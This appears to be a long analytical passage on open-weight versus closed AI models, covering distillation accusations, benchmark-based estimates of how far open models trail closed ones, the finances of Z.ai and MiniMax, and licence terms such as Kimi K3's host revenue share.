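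The real bills were probably lower, because part of each exchange is the customer's own question, which costs less than the model's answer. MiniMax would have spent little more than 1% of its yearly research compute budget. Lambert thought data on that scale could noticeably improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's share is too small to have mattered much. It is well under half of what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into small models, though Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

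Anthropic says it matched account records to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to senior staff at Moonshot, but outsiders cannot check the records. The most telling detail is that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. But a company that only wanted a good coding assistant might also switch quickly, and some of the traffic may have been for that purpose.

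In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai alongside DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. Some of the agencies' details don't fit this claim well. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after mid-2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot copied, but it is an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone use it this way. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude to write its own software as well as for distillation, so some of what Anthropic counted could have been ordinary use.

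Calling distillation the core is also hard to reconcile with how reasoning models learn. Epoch AI points out that developers normally have to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning. Training on copied answers can shorten that work but doesn't replace it.

### The replies

Moonshot has responded most directly to accusations of distillation, in the case of its model Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that a Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had gone public only 15 days before K3 launched. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, but a weaker one against the claim that it used some of them late in post-training, since a company can collect and train on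 a few billion tokens in two weeks.

Huang Zhenxin also denied the charge and attributed K3's performance to new designs. 李 reports that Moonshot credited design changes with making K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and dislikes open-weight releases, conceded at the time that distillation could not account for K3's performance. OpenAI nevertheless accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Moonshot may have copied a good deal and also had good ideas of its own.

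The Chinese government has both defended distillation and denied the accusations. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim about K3 and said distillation was common in both countries, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. By September the ministry was calling distillation a neutral technique and accusing Washington of a double standard, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. Beijing has also made the reverse accusation, as AFP reported in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the September advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

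Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether a model was trained on another model's output. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but they give this little weight because the web contains so much text written by Claude. Apertus has also named another company as its maker in some unexplained cases, which supports their caution.

### Contracts, and what a lab can withhold

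The experts Shen quotes argue that distillation is not theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. If that is right, a lab's main legal protection is its contract with the customer. A contract is hard to enforce against a company in another country that bought access through a reseller. It is easier to enforce against a small American or European developer, so the terms probably restrain that developer more than they restrain Alibaba.

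Some open-weight licences now cover outputs as well. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, then the strongest American open-weight model. Its licence makes users display a "Built with Muse" notice and requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to negotiate separately. Lambert (2026) notes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that these conditions extend to the model's outputs and anything derived from it, so developers can't be sure they may train on them. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant cases. R1's licence, by contrast, expressly permits distillation.

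Closed labs can also make copying harder by hiding a model's reasoning, verifying who their customers are, and banning accounts that send thousands of near-identical requests. The three US agencies recommend that labs subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, but this could also spoil the work of honest customers whose requests look similar. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that these methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning.

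A cut of that size would still leave between 1.3 and 13 billion of the 130 billion tokens in a campaign as large as MiniMax's, and between 15 and 150 billion tokens in one as large as Alibaba's. DeepSeek needed 4 billion for its student models. The remaining tokens would be less useful without the reasoning, but distillers may find ways around the defences, or Anthropic may fail to detect some distillers.

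A lab's most effective defence against copying is to keep its best model private or sell it only to chosen customers. This reduces the lab's revenue, but it stops competitors from training their own models on the outputs.

### Whether smaller developers can rely on it

Distillation looks likely to remain an option for narrow tasks. A company that wants a small model to check insurance claims can train it on answers from an open-weight model, which doesn't have to be a frontier model. The answers would cost a few thousand dollars, and nobody can withdraw the open-weight model if its licence is permissive. The largest savings in the R1 results came on the narrowest test.

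Distillation is less useful to a developer that wants to rival the frontier labs. The teacher has to be better than the developer's own model, so distillation helps it catch up but does little to help it get ahead. The developer also needs the leading labs to keep selling access to their best models, and the better the copying works, the less reason they have to do so. Open teachers only partly solve this problem. If some of the strongest open-weight models gained much of their ability from closed models, as OpenAI and Anthropic allege, a lab that cut off their developers would also slow down everyone who distils from those models.

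## How far open models trail closed ones

Most closed labs sell access to their best models, and open developers match those models some months later. Until then, no equivalent model is available to download. Researchers disagree about how long this lag is, mostly because they measure it with different tests.

### Counting the days for one model

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag in days. The count starts on the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high, and ends on the day anyone could first download the open model's weights.

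Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. No open model had overtaken K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

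The lag grows between open releases. If a new open leader came out every 60 days, and each was 64 days behind on arrival, the lag would climb from 64 to 124 days before dropping back, and would average 94. Measuring the lag at release therefore gives its lowest value. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days, but no outside host could download the model until November.

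| Open model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

The Progress Index can compare models from different years because they need not all take the same tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate from item response theory, a method from school examinations that works out pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the simplest version, the chance that model i solves task j is

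p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results. An old model and a new one can then share a scale, as long as other models have taken the tests of both.

### Averages over longer periods

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of about three months since January 2023, or seven points on its index of many benchmarks. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months and eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The rise from three months to four means little, because the first estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

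Epoch's rule is also generous to open models. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed one is significantly better, so DeepSeek-V2 "caught" GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, its four months would become six. The gap in points leads to a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that the best closed score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so eight points take

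8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Epoch and Raschka also disagree about Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch rated it level with the best closed model at the time, which makes its lag zero, while Raschka puts the lag at 71 days.

Mozilla instead compared open and closed models using METR's measure of the longest task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On its simplified fit, open models trail by about 4.4 months, and at any moment the best closed model handles tasks 1.74 times as long. Open models have been doubling their task length every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months, though forecasts of this kind rarely hold for that long.

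### Why private tests show a longer lag

A spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models were roughly eight to ten months behind closed ones on the eight private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret, and four to six months behind on the public ones. It set score thresholds for each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model reaching each one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag is 4.3 months for any threshold that o1-preview was the first closed model to reach and R1 the first open one.

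Public benchmark questions can leak into training data because people copy them onto websites that developers later download. A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing the answers, by building practice environments that closely resemble its tasks or by training several versions and keeping the one that scores best. Either way, the score rises more than the model's general ability.

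Suppose the best closed models have gained two points a month on some test and now score 60%. An open model that can really solve 44% of the tasks is eight months behind. If leaked questions and tuning add eight points, it scores 52% and appears to be four months behind.

This shortens the measured lag only if open developers do it more than closed ones. They may well, since a young company with few customers gets noticed through its scores, while large closed labs also learn from businesses that complain when a model fails. But this explanation is partly guesswork.

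The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), saw the same pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On a set that CAISI fixed in advance, it was about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 97% on a public set of school competition maths, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

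GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's overall scale. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so 460 points multiplies them by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

In June, Z.ai placed its open model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) instead rated it about level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Its scores on public maths tests fell by 5–10% when CAISI did not use a prompt that Z.ai had written for those tests.

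Amazon (2026) provided another comparison when it released Ergo. DeepSWE is a public test of software engineering. The second column covers tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of its training data.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Amazon's held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
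| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2 | 55.3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro led the public test but finished more than 20 points behind both of the newest closed models on the held-out test. GLM 5.3 tied with GPT-5.5 on the public test but finished 11 points behind it on the held-out one. Amazon sells access to Claude and wants customers for Ergo, so its choice of tasks deserves some suspicion, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also did well on them. A large gap in points does not necessarily mean a very long lag. K3.1 Pro was probably less than six and a half months behind on these tasks when it was released, because it beat GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April.

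Some private tests may exaggerate the lag. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a private maths benchmark, which could have helped its scores. To keep their questions secret, testers also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosts instead of the developers' own services, and some of these hosts run the models badly. CAISI avoided unreliable hosts by running the weights on its own machines and checking that it could reproduce the developers' published results.

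### Where closed models keep an edge

Open models have roughly caught up in some kinds of coding. In July, Kimi K3 came first in the testing site Arena's ranking of website code, where developers vote without knowing which model wrote what. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, and this was the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese commentary.

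Closed models' clear lead in expert office work had almost disappeared by late October, though Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Mozilla reported that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, where graders compare two models' work. On the usual Elo scale, a chess-style rating, that means winning about 63% of comparisons. 凤凰网 puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866 points and K3.1 Pro at 1,846, which means Opus would win only about 53%.

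Other gaps are wider. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts scattered through a million-token text, while DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computing, Amazon measured scores of 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra, 61.2 for Opus 5.5, 35.7 for K3.1 Pro and 21.3 for its own Ergo. On its *Open-weight models* page, Epoch AI puts open models about seven months behind closed ones at judging from photographs how far the assembly of IKEA furniture has progressed.

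Government testers have studied hacking skills most closely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks. On the network it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It cannot tell whether models stall on the network because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

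In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its hacking index, was six to seven months behind closed models. In a preliminary joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest closed models. Part of this lag is deliberate. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights. Hacking tests are therefore a poor guide to what Moonshot could have built.

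### Unreleased models and changing indexes

Every public measurement dates a closed model from its release, but labs often finish models long before that. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training Mythos, its most capable model at the time. If that delay also applied to Fable 5.1, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December would be nearly seven months instead of three. Open developers also need time between training and release, so a fair correction would be smaller.

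The public lag is the right figure for studying price competition, because customers can only buy what is on sale. The private lag better reflects what each developer knows how to build.

The size of the gap also depends on the index. On 23 October, Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its other scale, the Intelligence Index. That put it behind only Opus 5.5, on 58, and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New closed models explain at least some of this change, but Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests between versions, which is why Raschka used the Progress Index.

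Developers' own choices of benchmarks are even worse guides. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 30 on which K3 beat Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5. A reader could conclude from this list that K3 was ahead of OpenAI's best model or well behind Anthropic's.

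A model can also match another's score without being as useful. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own mix of tests, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software around Fable, such as the coding tool Claude Code, and partly to the difference between benchmarks and real work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks open models sometimes lack "generalization magic juice", meaning their skills carry over less well to unfamiliar problems. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in this being true, but the results on private tests support his view.

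Size is another obstacle. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits each it needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, over 60 times what a 24-gigabyte gaming card holds. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for such cards match the frontier within about a year. A developer limited to one such card is therefore further behind than any of the averages suggest.

### Chinese and American open models

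Chinese companies have mostly led open-model development since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The analysis of 17 benchmarks gave results that hardly changed after that date when it counted only Chinese open models. On Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind closed models on 3 December, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A company that forbids Chinese models therefore faces a lag of about six months instead of three.

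Ergo, which had been out for only two days, took the American lead from Meta's Muse Spark Open. Muse Spark Open scored 56.6 on the public DeepSWE test, well below Ergo, K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3. Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on Amazon's held-out tasks, so the national gap might be less than three months for some kinds of work.

The best open models come from a handful of companies. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists the models that K3.1 Pro had overtaken, and the other open contenders came from Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Z.ai and Alibaba have also been near the top, though Alibaba now keeps some of its best models closed. Mozilla found that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's August top ten.

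If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the lag on 3 December would have been an estimated 93 to 177 days, since Ergo was available. If Amazon had also kept Ergo closed, the lag could have been longer, depending on how good the remaining Chinese models were. One company's decision can therefore change the lag by up to three months, about as much as all the progress that researchers dispute.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

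Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that until July 2026, American officials and AI executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Kimi K3 made those estimates look out of date.

Cloutier and colleagues think the lag has been shrinking for years. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a closed lab introduced a new kind of ability, and ask how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. An open model first matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT's launch. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the current era of agents, they matched Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 in six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

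This rests on three eras, and the lag halves in the last step only if it is measured from Opus 4.5. The analysis of 17 benchmarks instead found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing a lag of four to eight months that has narrowed over two years. Most of these estimates for 2025 and 2026 fall between three and ten months, and they vary more with the choice of tests than over time. I don't think they establish a lasting trend in either direction.

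### How much a few months are worth

If open models continue to trail closed ones by only a short time, a closed lab's profits on each new model may not last. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's launch raised the question of how long American labs can charge top prices. Mozilla's Krikorian told Axios that the labs' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious threat.

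Suppose a lab spends $2 billion developing a model, which then earns $600 million a month above the cost of serving it until an open model matches it, and nothing afterwards. A four-month lead would bring in $2.4 billion and cover the development cost, but a three-month lead would bring in only $1.8 billion, so nobody who expected the shorter lead would invest.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that a lab has only one model to sell. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era. With a four-month lag, the two companies have usually released two more by the time an open model matches the first, so customers who want the best can switch to a newer one. Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since Claude Code's general release in May 2025, during the era when open models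 caught up fastest. The total is not broken down by model, but it would be hard to explain if a short lead were worth little.

The lag could also grow if AI speeds up research mainly at the labs that have the best AI, which METR's findings at Anthropic make plausible. Using Epoch's figures, if the closed frontier rose by 28 points a year instead of 14 while open models kept gaining 14, an eight-point gap would become 22 points after a year, and the lag would grow from about seven months to more than nine. If open models sped up just as much, the gap would stay at eight points but the lag would halve to about three and a half months. A shorter lag therefore doesn't always mean a smaller gap in ability.

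By Raschka's figures, the best closed score on the Progress Index rose by roughly 14 points between early June and the start of September 2026, and by roughly 31 in the next three months. K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag on 3 December may therefore have meant a bigger difference in ability than the same lag would have in the summer. One fast quarter may be luck, since a single strong model can cause it. But if the closed labs keep up that pace, an open model that arrives 64 days late will be further behind in ability than K3.1 Pro was.

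## Who pays for a model that is given away

Open models can stay within months of closed ones only while somebody pays to train the next version. Most open developers keep their finances private, but Z.ai and MiniMax have had to publish theirs since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the first half of 2026, both companies had several times as much revenue as a year earlier and spent more than twice their revenue on research. The Z.ai figures below come from the company's unaudited *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

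| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan ($142 million) | $116.6 million |
| Share from selling access to its models | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Gross profit | 252 million yuan ($37 million) | $20.8 million |
| Research and development | 2,131 million yuan ($317 million) | $296.9 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,964 million yuan ($292 million) | $293 million |

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, which is mostly the cost of running the models. The adjusted loss excludes items such as share-based pay. Z.ai earns most of its other revenue by installing models for businesses, and MiniMax earns the rest of its revenue from apps such as its video generator.

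The leading closed labs earn far more. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July and that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion earlier in the year. At its July rate, Anthropic would earn Z.ai's six-month revenue in about 19 hours. A run rate projects recent sales over a whole year, so it overstates what Anthropic earned between January and June, but Anthropic still earned far more than Z.ai.

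Z.ai kept about 26% of its revenue as gross profit. To pay for its research at that margin, it would need sales of

2,131 ÷ 0.264 = 8,100 million yuan

in six months, or about 8.5 times what it had. MiniMax, with a margin of 18%, would need about 14 times its sales. The Standard cites a J.P. Morgan forecast of 5 billion yuan in revenue for Z.ai in the whole of 2026. That would leave about 4 billion for the second half, and a gross profit equal to half of what the company spent on research in the first.

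### Selling access to one's own model

Installing models on customers' own machines made up 74% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025 but 13.5% in the first half of 2026, while sales through its own service grew 28-fold in a year. The company says it cut back on installation because its models had become good enough for customers to pay by use. Open weights may also have made installation harder to charge for, since a customer with capable engineers can install the models without paying Z.ai, though the company does not give this as a reason.

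The change made the business bigger but less profitable per yuan of sales. Z.ai's gross margin fell from 50% to 26%, because it has to pay for computing on every request it answers. MiniMax's margin rose from 12% to 18% over the same period.

Customers still pay the developer when rival hosts can sell the same model, partly because the developer can sell it first. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights, so the first customers could only buy from Moonshot. A developer with its own chips can also take orders that hosts have to refuse for lack of machines. Z.ai says it serves its models from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and has cut the cost of each token by 80% since January. In August it also released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2.

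### Investors' money

Investors cover the rest. MiniMax had about $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, enough for a little over two years at its current rate of loss, and has raised more since. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May and is preparing for a possible Hong Kong listing, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, an August 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

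In June Z.ai's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion), roughly 450 times its annualised revenue, though the shares had lost nearly half their value by late August. A price that high makes sense only if investors think Z.ai will one day charge much more than the cost of computing, whether by staying ahead of its rivals, collecting fees from hosts or keeping some of its models closed. Investors therefore fund open models now but also add to the pressure to close them later.

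### Selling chips and cloud services

Some investors have a second reason to pay. NVIDIA, for example, gains whenever more companies run models on its chips. It has put about $800 million into Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. That would cover about 15 months of research at Z.ai's rate of spending. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that NVIDIA was in advanced talks about deeper involvement, with options ranging from buying more shares to hiring Reflection's core team. If NVIDIA hired the team, one of the few independent American developers of large open models would become part of the firm that already dominates the chip layer.

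Alibaba gives models away to attract customers to its cloud. Sharma, a legal scholar, compares this with the way Huawei sold telecoms networks abroad, and in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) sums up the method as "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency." Amazon published its Ergo model in December. It also runs the largest cloud business and can earn money from customers who rent its machines to use the model.

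These firms can afford to give models away for longer than Z.ai or MiniMax can. But their kind of openness decentralises the market least, because they earn the money back from chips and cloud services, where the largest firms are strongest.

### The Kimi K3 licence, clause by clause

Moonshot owns neither a chip business nor a large cloud, and instead tries to make money by charging companies that host its model. The Kimi K3 licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge, subject to five conditions.

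1. Anyone who passes the model on must keep the copyright notice, and every user must obey the law.
2. A "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose, if its total revenue is above $20 million over any 12 months in a row. Such a business gives other people access to a language model in a way that lets them control the inputs, settings or training data. The definition leaves out products that use a model only inside particular features, and services that merely pass requests to other hosts.
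3. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".
4. The second and third conditions do not apply to a company that uses K3 only internally, or to anyone who reaches it through Moonshot or a host that Moonshot has certified.
5. Moonshot gives no warranty and accepts no liability.

The two $20 million thresholds are easy to confuse. The one for hosts applies to the yearly revenue of the whole corporate group, including income unrelated to AI. A tiny hosting service owned by a large telephone company would therefore need a contract.

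| User | Contract with Moonshot? | Must display "Kimi K3"? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that runs K3 for its own staff | No | No |
| Software firm with $120 million a year that builds K3 into one feature | No | No |
| New host with $5 million a year | No | No |
| Host with $50 million a year | Yes | No |
| Large cloud company | Yes | Yes, if the service earns over $20 million a month |

The second condition also covers more than hosting. A company whose hosting business is above the threshold needs the agreement for "any commercial purpose", so Microsoft would need one even to put K3 in an office program it sells.

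Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the yearly threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The requirement was new, as Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 had added only the rule about displaying the name (Willison, 2026, *13 posts tagged “kimi”*). Companies could already make commercial deals under the older licence, though. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot said in March 2026 that Cursor was using it through the host Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

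### What a 30% share does to prices

Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not settled how to divide revenue, who could have access to data or how to check the hosts' token counts. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud providers. Alibaba was also seeking a revenue share from major users of its new open model.

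A revenue share raises the lowest price at which a host can sell. If the host keeps a fraction 1 − s of each sale and it costs v to serve a million tokens, the host breaks even at

p = v ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose serving a million output tokens costs $9. Without a fee, competition could push the price down to $9. With a fee of 30% of revenue, hosts lose money at any price below $12.86, which is 43% higher. The fee adds training cost back into the price of every request, though openness had seemed to leave that cost with the developer alone.

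Prices at the launch fit this but don't prove it. When Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers on OpenRouter, most of which charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With Qwen3-32B, which has no such fee, choosing among hosts had cut one bill by 38%. But Willison checked on the first day, and hosts that were short of machines had little reason to undercut anyone. Moonshot's own price may also have been close to the cost of serving such a large model.

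The fee would be worth a lot to Moonshot. Z.ai makes 26 yuan of gross profit on every 100 yuan of sales and has to provide the machines, while a developer that collected 30% of a host's sales would get 30 yuan without providing any machines. A host with Z.ai's costs would spend 74 yuan on expenses and 30 on the fee, and so lose 4 yuan on every 100 yuan of sales. Only hosts with lower costs or higher prices could afford the full 30%, which is a reason to expect Moonshot to accept less from some of them.

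Other open models limit the effect of K3's fee. A host that finds K3 too expensive can sell a GLM or DeepSeek model instead, and customers who need only a moderately capable model will probably choose the cheaper one. The fee has the most effect when K3 is clearly the best model that anyone can download, as it was in late July.

Contracts can also take away freedoms that the licence grants. Databricks, a data company that hosts Kimi models, describes them in its terms as "proprietary models developed by Moonshot". The terms forbid customers to use the models or their outputs to build anything that competes with them, and let Databricks suspend customers it suspects of doing so. The K3 licence has no such rule, so a firm that downloads K3 may train a rival model on its answers. Customers who can't run a model of 2.8 trillion parameters themselves, and rent a Kimi model from Databricks instead,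 get something much closer to a closed model.

### Meta's route from open to closed and halfway back

After years of publishing the weights of its Llama models, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. In August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters. In October it released two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and a few days later it published the weights of a large model, Muse Spark Open.

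Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Lambert thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had already replaced 1.2 with 1.3. Lambert ranks Meta's Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. So Meta has resumed publishing weights, but for an older model, and it now sells its newest models only as a service.

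Under Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, users must accept a policy on what they may do with the model, in addition to the display notice and the limits on outputs described earlier. Companies may use the model internally for research and applications. The threshold for a separate licence is $20 million in monthly revenue, twelve times Moonshot's threshold for hosts. A host with revenue of $100 million a year could therefore sell Muse Spark Open without asking Meta, but would need a contract to sell Kimi K3.

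Lambert says other well-known open developers set revenue limits so they can arrange a share of hosts' sales. He doubts that complicated licences have so far decided which models people adopt, and almost nobody obeys the rules about displaying a model's name. But he considers such licences an unnecessary risk for a lab trying to win users back.

### Whether openness survives success

Moonshot's original Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later models, according to Interconnected. The open models brought Moonshot users in America, and the company made its licence stricter after K3 made it famous. Alibaba reserved the most advanced version of Qwen for its own cloud after its open models became popular.

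A hypothetical developer shows why this might happen. Customers want to buy $400 million of access to its model each month, and its gross margin is 26%, the same as Z.ai's. At first it has enough machines to serve only $100 million of that demand, and if the weights are open, outside hosts serve the rest. Later it has enough machines to serve everyone, but if the weights are open, hosts still win half the sales. The price is the same in both periods.

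| Developer's monthly gross profit | Closed | Open, hosts pay nothing | Open, hosts pay 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of machines | $26 million | $26 million | $116 million |
| Enough machines | $104 million | $52 million | $112 million |

While the developer has too few machines to meet demand, letting others host its model for free loses it no sales, because it could not have served those customers anyway. Once it has enough machines, free hosting halves its profit, and it would do better to close the model. A revenue share removes most of that incentive, because the developer then earns about as much from a host's customer as from its own. Charging hosts may therefore keep weights available for longer, though with weaker competition between hosts.

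The example leaves out that a closed developer can collect a share from cloud companies by licensing its model to them, which weakens this conclusion. Publishing must then pay for itself in other ways, for instance by winning customers who insist on holding the weights. The example also assumes that free hosts would not cut the price. If they did, the middle column would look worse.

The real cases are few and don't all fit. Meta had plenty of computing hardware when it returned to open weights, and it earns most of its money from advertising. Z.ai, whose sales grew fivefold in a year, still published GLM-5.3. Successful developers more commonly seem to publish some models and reserve the best ones, or the right to resell them, for paying customers.

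New Western developers are mostly still trying to win attention. Lambert wrote in mid-October that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. By then, the French company Mistral had announced the scores of Mistral Large 4 but had not released its weights. Lambert also finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and ability. If that continues, Meta, Amazon and Reflection may soon face the same choice as Moonshot.

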